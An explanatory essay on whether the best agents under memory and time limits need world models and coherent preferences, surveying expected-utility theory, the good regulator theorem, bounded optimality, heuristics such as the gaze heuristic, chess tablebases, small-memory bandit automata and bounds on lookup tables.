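# Do the Best Agents Under Compute Limits Need World Models and Coherent Preferences?

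## What the theorems say about unlimited agents, and what a compute-bounded optimum is

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Since the 1940s, mathematicians, economists and engineers have proved theorems about the best possible agent, and two conclusions recur. An ideally rational agent chooses as if it had assigned a number to every outcome and were maximising the average, and an agent that controls its surroundings well must in some sense contain a model of them. The classical proofs put no limit on how much the agent may compute. Animals and computers have limited memory and time, and whether the best agent under such limits also needs consistent preferences and a model of its world is a separate question, on which researchers disagree.

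A policy is the rule that maps what an agent has observed (and its goal, if it has one) to an action. A program is the code that produces a policy on a particular machine. Different programs can produce the same policy. For example, one route-finder may search a map and another may look up stored directions, yet both give the same route for every trip. The classical theorems are about policies, while limits on memory and time apply to programs.

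### Expected utility and the money pump

Utility is a number that measures how much an agent wants an outcome. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Early in the twentieth century, some economists doubted that such numbers meant anything. Someone who picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk has shown how they rank the drinks, but not how much more they want one than another.

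John von Neumann's answer, which Schwarz sets out in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, was to offer the agent lotteries. Give some reward *a* the utility 0 and a better reward *b* the utility 1. If the agent is indifferent between a third reward *c* and a lottery with a 4/5 chance of *a* and a 1/5 chance of *b*, then *c* has utility 1/5. The method works only for preferences with a certain structure, which four axioms describe:

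- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, then some lottery over A and C is worse than A but still better than B, and another is better than C but still worse than B.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a lottery that gives A with some probability and otherwise C is at least as good as the same lottery with B in A's place.

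(Schwarz lists a fifth condition, that only the final chances of each reward matter. It holds automatically if a lottery is defined as a probability distribution over outcomes.) Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent's preferences meet these conditions if and only if the agent ranks all lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The function is unique except for its zero and its unit, which are also the only differences between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. An agent is coherent if its choices fit such a function.

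The theorem constrains an agent's choices but not how it makes them. Schwarz stresses that habits and rules of thumb can also maximise expected utility. If calculating takes time or effort, stopping to calculate will generally have lower expected utility than doing one of the acts under consideration.

The theorem also gives no reason to obey the axioms, so philosophers use money-pump arguments to provide one. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson describes an academic who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate post at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant post at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. A dean who charges $20 per swap can return the academic to the original contract after three swaps, $60 poorer, and then start again.

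An academic with foresight would see where the swaps lead and refuse the second one, so Gustafsson reorders the offers. If the three posts are labelled A, B and C in that order, the academic prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The dean first asks for a small fee to let the academic keep A and leave. If the academic refuses, the dean offers to exchange A for B, and after a second refusal, A for C. The academic reasons backwards from the last offer, where they would take C over A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and they would take B. The first offer is then a choice between B and A minus the fee, so the academic pays if the fee is small enough, even though refusing all three offers would have kept A for free. Gustafsson finds compelling arguments of this type for completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity he finds only what he calls almost a money-pump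 argument.

The victims in these stories know the whole sequence of offers in advance and can reason through it without using any compute. That assumption is fair in a theory of ideal rationality, but it doesn't hold under a compute limit.

### The good regulator theorem

The classical result about knowledge comes from cybernetics, the mid-century science of control. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a system whose state *s* is random, a regulator that responds with *r*, and an outcome *z* that depends only on *s* and *r*. In the usual example, the regulator is a thermostat, the system is the weather, the response is heating or cooling, and the outcome is room temperature. They called a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and is zero when one outcome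 is certain.

Their proof starts by supposing that an optimal regulator sometimes gives one response to a state *s* and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability towards the response whose outcome is already more common would make the distribution of outcomes more lopsided and lower its entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. Each state must therefore lead to a single outcome. Several responses may still produce that outcome, and a regulator could choose among them at random, but Conant and Ashby count this as needless complexity and keep just one. The simplest optimal regulator thus responds to each state in one fixed way, which makes *r* a function of *s*, and this is all that "model" means in the theorem.

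The Good Regulator Theorem requires very little of a "model". The model is a function from the system's state to the regulator's response, and Harwood points out in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) that this function may be constant. If one response yields the same outcome whatever the system does, a regulator that always gives that response reduces the outcome's entropy to zero, and so counts as a model of a system it ignores. Wentworth (2021) adds in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the proof lets the regulator see the state directly, so a regulator that only copies its input would also count. The theorem also judges regulators by how low they make the outcome's entropy, even if the outcome is bad. A commenter on Wentworth's post imagined a town whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. A regulator that does nothing makes the rubbish certain, so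 it is optimal by this standard.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a more careful version. Suppose an agent, from suitable starting points, keeps itself and its environment within some set of acceptable states forever. For each of the agent's internal states, define its belief as the set of environment states that can occur alongside it. The agent's beliefs then change over time just as a reasoner's would if it knew the environment's laws and saw the agent's observations, though the reasoner might sometimes forget something. An observer can therefore describe any successful regulator as having beliefs, but the description may be trivial. A doorstop, for example, has one internal state and so one belief, which never changes. Virgo and colleagues conclude that every good regulator can be said to have a model only if trivial models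 count. They do not draw Conant and Ashby's conclusion that a designer must begin by building a model.

### Recoverable, stored, used to plan

The examples of the doorstop and the detective show how much depends on what "has a world model" means. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) reports that research communities define the term so differently that results under one definition cannot be compared with results under another. In this report, a world model is information sufficient to predict the consequences of actions, and an agent can have it in three ways.

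Richens and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an outsider who watches a sufficiently capable agent pursue many different goals can recover an approximate model of how the environment responds to actions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings or act at random. Such theorems specify how good the agent must be, and at how many goals. Being able to recover a model from behaviour implies nothing about how the agent works inside, just as someone could redraw a map from a long enough table of correct directions even though no part of the table is a map.

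The model may also be stored inside the agent, as a component that itself carries the information. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) defines a world model in roughly this sense, as an internal model of the hidden state, of how observations arise from that state, and of how actions change it. Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem also concerns stored models. The regulator receives some data, must choose what to keep, and only later learns which of many decision problems it faces. The theorem assumes that the regulator acts optimally and keeps no more information than it needs. It also assumes that the possible problems are varied enough that, whenever two bodies of data support different conclusions about the system, at least one problem calls for different actions. What the regulator keeps must then match, one for one, the probabilities of the system's states given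 the data, so a constant policy no longer counts as a model.

Finally, the agent may plan by running the model forward to compare the consequences of candidate actions. Richard Sutton's 1990 Dyna architecture did this explicitly, combining real experience, model learning and planning in one loop. Planning requires a stored model, but an agent could have one and never use it to plan.

Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) named this family of results. A selection theorem infers something about an agent's structure from the performance that a process such as evolution or training selected it for. The money-pump arguments and the good regulator theorem can both serve as examples. Unlike some older results, a selection theorem shows that an agent must have a certain structure, not just that it can. Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) observes that classical control theory showed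 how an optimal controller can use a world model, but not that it has to use one.

### The best program a machine can run

Most of these theorems don't penalise agents for the computation they use. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that the ideal policy for AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment, maximises expected reward without taking the agent's own computation into account. But even an environment with a short description can take a lot of computation to predict.

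*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) includes the agent's computation in the definition of the optimum. The paper starts with an environment E and a utility function U, which scores whole histories of that environment. U belongs to the designer, and the agent need not represent it. V(*f*, E, U) is the score of a policy *f*, averaged over environments if the designer is unsure which one the agent will meet. The unbounded optimum is the policy with the highest V among all policies, and its definition doesn't refer to a machine.

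Now add a machine M. At each tick of the clock it executes a limited number of a program's instructions, takes in an observation and puts out an action, which may be no action at all if the program is still working. Let Agent(*l*, M) be the policy that results when M runs program *l*, delays included. The bounded optimum is the program

l_opt = argmax V(Agent(l, M), E, U), where l ranges over the programs that M can run.

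A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, and at least one of them must score highest. A real machine can therefore meet this standard, but the argument doesn't provide a way to find the best program. Russell and Subramanian say they cannot yet identify it for chess on a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory.

They compare bounded optimality with three other standards. Perfect rationality, the unbounded optimum, requires the best action at every instant, and no program achieves it in any non-trivial environment. Calculative rationality requires only that the agent eventually return what would have been the right choice when it started thinking. A chess program that searches every line to the end meets this standard but loses on time, because it might need 10^50 times as long as the rules allow. Metalevel rationality, which I. J. Good called type II, requires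 the best combination of computation and action for each decision. But choosing among computations is itself a computation, often harder than the original problem. Bounded optimality avoids this regress because it applies to the design as a whole. It takes into account the time the agent's program needs to run, but does not require the agent to justify each step by a further calculation.

Russell and Subramanian's worked case is a mail sorter, which must route each letter before the next one arrives. Its programs are sequences of ready-made rules, each with a quality and a running time, and at the deadline the machine acts on the best answer so far. Suppose there are three rules, with qualities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in a ten-second span. The 7-second rule alone finishes in time with probability 0.3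 and scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the 2-second rule and then the 5-second rule scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. No sequence scores higher, so this one is optimal even though it leaves out the rule that gives the best answers. The absence of planning here shows little, because Russell and Subramanian allowed the machine only fixed sequences of rules.

Strict optimality is also brittle, because a slightly faster machine may have a quite different best program. Russell and Subramanian therefore ignore constant factors, as computer scientists do when they compare algorithms. A program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if, for some constant *k*, it does at least as well in the worst case on a machine *k* times as fast (or with *k* times the memory) as any other program does on the original machine, for all environments above a certain complexity. The constant speeds up the machine rather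 than extending the deadline, because the agent can't slow the world down. This slack lets them build programs that are asymptotically optimal under any deadline, by chaining together programs made for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on units of time.

Asymptotic optimality allows a constant-factor slowdown, so it cannot be used to prove that an optimal agent has or lacks a component that adds only a constant factor to its running time. For example, a program that spends half its time maintaining a world model it never uses can still be asymptotically optimal, because a machine twice as fast makes up for the waste. The same program without the model can also be asymptotically optimal.

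### Why the conclusions do not carry over automatically

If a machine can run some program that produces the unbounded optimum, its bounded optimum scores just as well, and every theorem about optimal policies applies to it. The theorems may not apply when the machine can't run any such program.

If an unrestricted policy does badly after one particular history, one can change what it does there and leave the rest alone. Classical proofs often rely on this freedom. Conant and Ashby change the response to one state of the system while keeping the others fixed, and Wentworth's version solves a separate maximisation for each input. Leonard Savage's theorem on expected utility, as Charlie Steiner noted in a comment on Wentworth's *Selection Theorems*, assumes that an agent with two available acts can also follow one of them in some states of the world and the other in the rest. Steiner objected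 that human beings do not work like that. Programs on a small machine often do not either, because a special case takes up memory and checking for it takes time, so adding one may make the program worse at something it was doing well.

In a small example, an agent sees one of three equally likely signals, *a*, *b* or *c*. The signal then vanishes, and the agent must choose action A, B or C. It scores 1 if the action matches the signal and 0 if not. The unbounded optimum always chooses the matching action, so it scores 1.

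If the machine can carry only one bit from seeing the signal to acting, a program consists of a rule for setting the bit, given the signal, and a rule for choosing an action, given the bit. There are 2³ × 3² = 72 such programs. Because a bit has only two values, every program treats at least two of the three signals alike and can match at most two of them. The best score is therefore 2/3, which twelve of the 72 programs reach. Randomising does not help, because a randomised program's score is an average of the fixed programs' scores. One bounded optimum sets the bit to 0 for *a* and to 1 for *b* and *c*, then answers 0 with A and 1 with B.

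After *c* the program plays B and scores nothing. An unlimited agent could play C after *c* and keep its other answers the same. This program can play C after *c* without changing its answer to *a* only if it answers bit 1 with C, which gains a third of a point on *c* but loses a third on *b*. Sending *c* to bit 0 would make it play A after *c*, which is no better. The program is therefore the best possible within the compute limit, even though it is wrong after one signal in three.

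The action is still a function of the signal, so the agent still has a "model" in Conant and Ashby's thin sense. But it cannot keep a faithful record of the signal, because two states cannot distinguish three possibilities. Whether this lowers its score depends on the task. If *b* and *c* called for the same action, the agent could merge them and still score perfectly with one bit. The agent fails to maximise the utility its designer chose, but an observer could credit it with a different utility that rewards B after *c*, so the example alone does not show that limited agents are incoherent.

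A limit can change which behaviour is best, as well as lower the score. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, though both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When the game is repeated for a fixed and known number of rounds, the only equilibrium for unlimited players is to betray each other in every round. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman about players that are automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. If that number is less than exponential in the number of rounds, an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists.

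### Two opposed views

On one view, the best agent that a limited machine can run relies on lookup and heuristics. A heuristic is a rule that takes little computation and does well on the cases an agent meets, without using a model to compute the best action. Prediction takes a lot of computation even in worlds with simple descriptions, and an agent that spends its time predicting may act too late. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that research on artificial life has produced many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model, relying heavily on their bodies and surroundings. On this view, consistent preferences seem equally unnecessary. A program that fits the situations it encounters gains nothing from being consistent across situations it never will, and that consistency would take memory and time.

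The opposite view also starts from limited resources. A lookup table needs an entry for every possible input, and Schwarz calculates that just fifty yes-or-no facts combine into 2^50 possible worlds, more than a thousand trillion. If the facts are independent, fifty probabilities are enough to describe them all. An agent short of memory therefore has to exploit the regularities of its environment, and a compact description of those regularities that it can reuse across tasks is a world model. In Wentworth's theorem, the regulator keeps only the probabilities of the system's states because it has to save memory. There is a similar argument for coherent preferences. One set of goals takes less space than a separate preference for every pair of options, and an agent that trades in circles wastes resources that are already limited.

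## The case that the best limited agents need no world model

In the 1980s a typical mobile robot turned its sensor readings into an internal map, planned a route on it and only then moved. Much of its computation went into the map, which could be out of date before the robot acted on it. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, left out the map and connected his robots' sensors directly to their behaviours, so that they could "use the world as its own model", a phrase quoted in *Embodied Heuristics* (Gigerenzer, 2021).

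Brooks's robot Allen had three layers of control, all running at once. The lowest steered away from anything the sonar detected nearby. The middle layer picked a new random heading every ten seconds or so, and the top layer looked for distant open space and headed there, overriding the random heading. Allen could cross a room full of moving people without a map.

Brooks objected to world models partly because of the computation they require. A robot with a stored model must build it from sensor data, keep it current and search it, while a robot without one can measure the distance to a wall again whenever it needs to know where the wall is. Brooks also thought that researchers had misjudged what intelligence requires. They assumed that vision produces a neat formal description of the scene and worked on planning with it, without checking whether an animal's senses produce such a description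 or its behaviour needs one. He believed that most behaviour uses no representation.

Sensing can replace memory only for things the agent can sense when it needs them. Some animals get around this limit by leaving marks. Gigerenzer, a psychologist who studies simple decision rules, describes how scouts of the ant *Leptothorax albipennis* judge whether a crack in a rock is large enough for their colony. A scout wanders around the site for up to two minutes, laying a scent trail, then leaves. When it comes back, it wanders again and counts how often it crosses the trail. Smaller sites produce more crossings, so the ant can judge the size from this count without a map of the crack. At a site half the required size, ants cross their trails 1.96 times as often, close to the factor of two that geometry predicts.

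### Catching a ball

Gigerenzer's main example is the gaze heuristic, which he thinks players use to catch a high ball. Once the ball is high in the air, the player fixes their eyes on it, starts running, and adjusts their speed so that the angle of gaze stays constant. Richard Dawkins once wrote that such a player behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations, but the heuristic is much simpler.

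A related rule works from the moment of launch. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* describes it as running so that the ball appears to move at a constant velocity. Suppose there is no air resistance and the ball flies straight towards the player at horizontal speed *v*, staying in the air for *T* seconds. At time *t* its height above eye level is (g/2) × t × (T − t), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If the player is standing where the ball will land, the ball's horizontal distance from the player is v × (T − t). The tangent of the angle of gaze is height divided by distance, which equals gt/(2v) and so rises at a steady rate. If the ball will land behind the player, the tangent rises faster and faster, and if it will land in front, the rise slows down. The player therefore backs up when the rise speeds up and runs forward when it slows, without estimating *g*, *v*,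 *T* or the landing point.

Such a rule can be the best policy available. *Computational elements of natural vision* describes a calculation of the optimal way to run for a player whose vision is noisy and delayed. The four main catching heuristics in the literature are all optimal solutions when the player has time to watch the ball continuously. When the player's reaction time takes up more of the flight, or the balance of noise changes, the optimal policy can become predictive. These limits are on the senses rather than on computation, but they determine whether the best agent predicts.

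Human players may do some predicting too. In *The predictive outfielder*, Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) had people run to catch virtual balls whose size and gravity differed by up to 10% from those of a football on Earth. A player who relies only on the ball's apparent motion should react differently from one who assumes normal gravity. The paths and timing of the eleven participants whose data they kept fitted a model that continually predicts where and when the ball will land. In its simplest case, the model estimates the remaining flight time from how fast the ball rises in view, its apparent size, and stored values for its real diameter and Earth's gravity. The ball vanished for the last tenth of each flight, which gave participants an extra reason to predict. Even so, the experiment weakens the claim that people catch balls by the heuristic alone, though it doesn't affect the calculation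 that the heuristic is sometimes optimal.

Gigerenzer argues that heuristics save effort and, when the future is uncertain, may also give better answers than more elaborate calculations. For example, dividing money equally among the available assets has outperformed a Nobel Prize-winning method in the stock market that calculates the best mix from estimated returns and risks. He also points out that Savage restricted his theory of expected utility to "small worlds", where the agent can list every possible state and consequence. Savage thought it would be ridiculous to apply the theory to chess, or even to planning a picnic.

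Gigerenzer judges a heuristic by how well it achieves a given goal in a given environment, and he would not call this a search for the bounded optimum. He thinks economists who define bounded rationality as optimisation under constraints have misread Herbert Simon, who coined the term and wanted to study how people decide when they can't optimise. Someone who wants the best program for a limited machine can still take Gigerenzer's examples as candidates.

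### Lookup tables and left walls

Another, more general argument doesn't depend on finding a clever heuristic. If an environment has finitely many states, observations and actions, some finite lookup table scores as close as one likes to the unbounded optimum. Suppose each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, and each step's reward counts 90% as much as the one before, so the total can't exceed 10. A table can list the best possible policy's action for every sequence of up to 44 observations, then give the same action at every later step. Those later rewards add at most 10 × 0.9^44, or about 0.097, so the table loses less than 1% of the largest possible total, and a longer table loses less.

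The table does not simulate anything or compare outcomes. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, a report on attempts to prove that agent-like behaviour requires an agent-like structure, concedes that any policy that performs well may have a table version. High performance in a fixed, finite environment therefore cannot show that an agent plans with a model, or that it has one as a separate component. The obvious weakness of such tables is their size. The one above has about 35 trillion rows, even with only two possible observations per step.

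An outsider might still be able to recover a model from the table's answers, but in some environments this is impossible because the best policy contains no information about the environment's layout. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* gives the example of mazes without loops, which an agent can always solve by following the left wall. At each junction it turns left if it can, otherwise goes straight, otherwise turns right, and at a dead end it turns back. Since the corridors never rejoin, the agent goes down each one at most once in each direction, so it must reach the exit. The rule is the same for every maze, however large, so nobody could work out a particular maze's layout from it.

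The rule is optimal only if the score depends on reaching the exit and not on how long that takes. An agent with a map would usually get there sooner. In a maze with loops, a wall-follower can circle a detached block of wall forever. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* uses the example to warn that an attempt to prove that good agents have models can fail if the set of environments is too narrow, because a simple rule may be enough. Defenders of heuristics, in turn, face the question of how many useful tasks are like loop-free mazes.

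### Perfect chess by retrieval

Chess endgames show that lookup can work on a large scale. An endgame tablebase records the result of perfect play from every position with few enough pieces. Since 2018, the Syzygy tablebases have covered every position with up to seven pieces, kings included, except those in which castling is still possible. There are about 424 trillion distinct legal positions with seven pieces, and the seven-piece files take up about 18 terabytes, compared with about 150 gigabytes for the six-piece files. In one seven-piece position, the stronger side needs 549 moves to force checkmate, far more than any program could search during a game.

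A program that uses the Syzygy files still looks one move ahead. The files store results rather than moves, so the program generates each legal move, looks up the position it leads to, and picks the move with the best result. This takes a little knowledge of the rules. If the files stored the right move for each position, the program would need neither the lookahead nor the rules, though the files might need more space.

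Building a tablebase does require search. The builder starts by marking every position in which the side to move has been checkmated as lost. It then marks a position as won if the side to move can reach a lost position for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a won position for the opponent. The builder repeats these two steps until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. The procedure depends on the rules of chess, which are a complete model of the game.

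A tablebase plays no worse for having been built with a model, so its construction does not count against the view that the best agents need no world model, if that view is about the bounded optimum. Russell and Subramanian define the bounded optimum by how well a program performs on the machine, regardless of the work that went into finding it.

But the search does matter if we are asking which agents evolution or training will produce, because something has to produce the table's entries. An agent could in principle fill a table by trial and error, without a model. But a player who met a new seven-piece position every second would need about 13 million years to see them all, and seeing a position once doesn't reveal the best move. Tablebases are therefore good evidence that an agent can act without planning, but much weaker evidence that it can come to act well without a model having been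 used at some stage.

### A slot-machine player with 17 bits of memory

Liu and Halpern (2020), in *Bounded Rationality in Las Vegas*, studied how an agent with very little memory can learn to play a multi-armed bandit, which is a row of slot machines, or arms. Each arm pays 1 with its own fixed probability, which the agent doesn't know, and 0 otherwise. The standard Bayesian approach keeps a posterior, a probability distribution over these probabilities given every result so far. One such method, Thompson sampling, chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best one. Its average payoff approaches that of always playing the best arm, but its records grow without limit.

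Liu and Halpern's agent is a probabilistic finite automaton, which moves between its internal states partly at random. Its state records an aspiration level, the arm it is testing, and a counter. The aspiration level is a target payout probability *p*, which starts close to 1. The agent plays the current arm repeatedly. After a win it raises the counter by one with probability 1 − *p*, and after a loss it lowers the counter by one with probability *p*. If the arm's true payout probability is *μ*, the counter moves on average by μ(1 − p) − (1 − μ)p = μ − p per play. The counter therefore tends to rise if the arm's payout probability is above the target and to fall if it is below.

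If the counter reaches 20, the agent keeps the arm for good. If it falls to −3, the agent drops the arm and tests the next one. When every arm has failed, the agent lowers its aspiration level by one step and starts again with the first arm. Liu and Halpern made it much easier to reject an arm than to accept one because acceptance is permanent, while a rejected arm gets another chance at the next level. They note that the agent, rather like a human, starts out optimistic, gives bad results more weight than good ones, and sticks with an arm that was lucky early on.

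With 50 arms, 100 aspiration levels and 23 counter values, the automaton has 115,000 states, so its current state fits in 17 bits. After 50,000 plays, the payout probability of its chosen arm was on average 0.008 below that of the best arm. The gap was 0.003 for Thompson sampling and 0.025 for a common method that usually plays the arm with the best record but occasionally picks one at random. In separate runs, raising the number of aspiration levels from 50 to 100 cut the gap from 0.020 to 0.007, but raising it to 500 cut the gap only to 0.0065. Higher thresholds for the counter reduced the gap to 0.004.

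No finite automaton can close the gap completely, except in special cases such as a bandit with an arm that always pays. Liu and Halpern's proof has two cases. If the automaton can settle permanently on one arm, then for at least some ordering of the arms it has some chance of settling on the wrong one. If it never settles, then from each of its states it has some chance of soon playing a worse arm. Because there are only finitely many states, one of those chances is the smallest, so the losses never shrink to zero. Adding states can make the gap arbitrarily small, but cannot eliminate it.

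The automaton stores no posterior because it has too little memory for one. When it moves on from an arm, it erases the counter. Keeping a separate score out of 100 for each of 50 arms would require 100^50 states, or about 332 bits. That is twenty times the automaton's memory but still tiny for any computer, and Thompson sampling on 50 arms needs only 100 running totals. So the result matters mainly for agents with very little memory. Liu and Halpern also did not prove that their automaton is the best of its size. A rival design, which also stores no posterior, compares two arms at a time and eliminates the loser. It ended with a gap of 0.007 and used slightly fewer states.

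### Worlds too big to model

An ordinary computer can fully model a bandit with 50 arms, but Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton argue that most problems worth solving are too large for that. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out their big world hypothesis, which is that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. They argue that faster computers will not change this, because the world becomes more complex as computing power grows. One reason is that the world includes other agents' computers.

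An agent in a big world cannot hold a complete model of it. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues write in *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) that such an agent has to take in, keep and discard the right information. In a talk at Amii, a Canadian AI institute, Javed concluded that algorithms that use little compute and never stop learning are a promising approach (*AI Seminar Series 2023*). An agent that learns this way tracks the part of the world it is currently in and doesn't try to learn a fixed solution for the whole world.

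*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalises the idea mathematically by placing the agent inside its environment. One such environment is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that turn on and off depending on their neighbours' states, in which one can build a working computer. An agent in this world is a finite patch of cells, so the world is always larger than the agent. There are always sequences of inputs and outputs that the agent cannot produce.

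Lewandowski and colleagues then define a goal for the agent called interactivity. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Interactivity is the complexity of the agent's future behaviour minus the complexity of that behaviour given the agent's past, so it is high when behaviour is intricate but predictable from experience. They prove that if an agent pursuing a practical version of this goal ever stops learning, it does worse than it could have. The proof depends on the choice of goal, because the practical version measures how much better a predictor does when it keeps learning than when it is frozen, and that difference is zero by definition once learning stops. The goal also rewards prediction directly, and their training method uses a model to generate future experience. Their work supports the claim that agents are smaller than their worlds,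 but it gives no reason to think that the best agents have no world model.

The big world hypothesis is as much a problem for complete lookup tables as for complete models. According to the notice for Javed's talk, the agent can represent neither the optimal policy nor the optimal value function (the expected future reward from each situation), even with unlimited data. Whatever a small agent stores, whether a model, a table or a set of rules, will be incomplete.

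### The reply that a partial model is still a model

Critics of the view accept that a limited agent cannot model everything, but say that it doesn't need to. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a world model's state has to preserve the answers to the questions it is meant for, not reproduce every observation. *AI in a vat* (2025) considers how to build a simulated world for testing a simple robot. The simulation can leave out quantum effects and regions of the planet that the robot can't reach. In principle, the robot could be unable to tell a compressed version of its "effective world" from a full simulation, however intelligent it was.

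*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model restricted to one agent's behaviour can be finite even when a complete model of the environment must be infinite. In the paper's example, the environment holds a single hidden bit. One action resets the bit by coin flip, the other leaves it alone, and the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit after each action. An agent that keeps leaving the bit alone can collect any number of readings, and each new balance of ones and zeros justifies a different degree of confidence about the bit. A complete model therefore needs infinitely many states, even though the environment has only two. But if the agent is a controller with three memory states that never leaves the bit alone more than twice before resetting it, only seven degrees of confidence can arise, so a model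 restricted to what this controller does is finite. Baltieri and colleagues set the controller no task, so they don't show that it is the best agent for anything.

Defenders of the view can answer that if any useful trace of the world counts as a partial model, the claim that good agents have models is as empty as it was for the doorstop. The definition of a world model as information sufficient to predict the consequences of actions provides a test, and the examples give different results. When Liu and Halpern's automaton has settled on arm 7 with an aspiration level of 60%, its state implies that arm 7 pays out roughly 60% of the time and that the other arms probably do no better. This is a stored partial model, though not a posterior. Each entry in a tablebase predicts how the game will end with best play, but not the positions along the way. The wall-following rule predicts nothing about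 the maze. The gaze heuristic doesn't estimate where the ball will land, although it works only because thrown balls follow a particular kind of curve.

The clearest cases of success without a model are the wall-follower and the gaze heuristic, and each does a single job in a narrow range of conditions. Theorems that recover a model from behaviour apply instead to agents that can pursue many different goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends these theorems to somewhat less general agents. *General agents contain world models* concludes that where the world is too large for an agent to learn an accurate model, no agent is guaranteed to succeed at a wide range of long tasks.

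## The case that compute limits favour compressed, reusable models

An agent that makes the same trip every day can store the turns. If it must be ready to travel between any two of a town's 1,000 addresses, it needs either 999,000 sets of directions or one street map. Each new address would then require about 2,000 more sets of directions, but only a line or two on the map.

This argument from size is the main reason to think that a shortage of memory pushes agents towards models. The essay *GAZP vs. GLUT* illustrates how fast tables grow. A table of the products of any two numbers from 1 to 100 has 10,000 entries. A table of every possible conversation of twenty ten-word remarks, using the 850 words of Basic English, would have about 10^586 entries. The essay also notes that a table is sometimes the better choice, for instance when computing power is plentiful in advance but scarce at the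 moment of use. Chess tablebases are an example.

### The smallest possible table

Suppose a black box maps bit strings to bit strings, and its answers always match some function f. Testing alone cannot show whether the box computes f or looks up the answers in a table, but knowing the length of its program can help. Harwood's *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) derives a minimum length for a table that gives the same answers, so a program shorter than that minimum cannot be a lookup table.

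On Harwood's definition, a lookup table stores a representation of every input and every output, and finds its answer by searching for the input. The representations can be abbreviations, so a program might replace billion-bit strings with short codewords, search the codewords, and expand the one it needs.

Let the table have m cells, half of them for inputs and half for outputs. Let n_i be the number of cells that contain string i, and l_i the length of that string's codeword. The length of the table is then

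L = Σ n_i × l_i.

The codewords cannot all be short, because the program has to tell where one ends and the next begins. The Kraft–McMillan inequality expresses this as a budget. A codeword of length l uses up 2^−l, and the total cannot exceed 1, so two one-bit codewords exhaust the budget, as do four two-bit codewords. The best way to spend it is to give the shortest codewords to the commonest strings. Minimising L under this constraint gives l_i = log2(m/n_i), and the shortest table has length

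L_min = Σ n_i × log2(m/n_i) = m × H,

where H is the entropy, in bits, of the string in a cell picked at random.

For example, a table with eight inputs and eight different outputs has 16 distinct strings. Each needs 4 bits, for a total of 64 bits. If the outputs are instead four yeses and four noes, each input still needs 4 bits, but each output needs only log2(16/4) = 2 bits, so the total falls to 48 bits.

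When N inputs and N outputs are all distinct, m = 2N and the bound is 2N × log2(2N) bits. It first exceeds 10,000 at N = 502, so a 10,000-bit program that is right on 502 such inputs is not a table in this sense. Harwood's example is a million-bit program that appends a thousand zeros to its input, for which about 31,500 correct answers are enough. The bound leaves out the code for searching and for expanding codewords, so a real table would be longer. A program that passes the test may still compute a different function that agrees with f on the inputs tried.

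### Indexes and mixtures

Harwood calls this a hard bound, but it depends on the table storing its inputs. Commenters on the post asked about programs that calculate a table position from the input. If the inputs are the numbers from 1 to N, a program can go straight to row x for input x, and the table needs to hold only the outputs. With N distinct outputs, the bound falls to N × log2(N) bits, so a 10,000-bit program has to be right on about 1,003 inputs before we can rule out that it is using a table.

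The gap is much wider for an agent with few actions to choose from. If an agent uses two actions equally often, then by Harwood's formula a 10,000-bit program cannot be a table once it has chosen correctly in 792 situations. But an indexed table needs only one bit per situation, so 10,000 bits could hold nearly 10,000 correct choices. The table still grows with every new situation. At one bit per row, the 35-trillion-row table that comes within 1% of the best possible total would fill 4.4 terabytes.

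Programs that combine a table with a rule are harder to exclude. Harwood discusses a function that squares the last digit of a number. A program can extract the digit by a rule and then look up its square in a table of ten rows. The program is tiny and correct for every whole number, and Harwood counts it as computing the function because the rule for extracting the digit captures something real about the function. Harwood agreed with a commenter that ruling out a table anywhere in the program would require counting the distinct outputs instead of the inputs tested. An agent with four actions has only four distinct outputs, so that count would exclude almost nothing.

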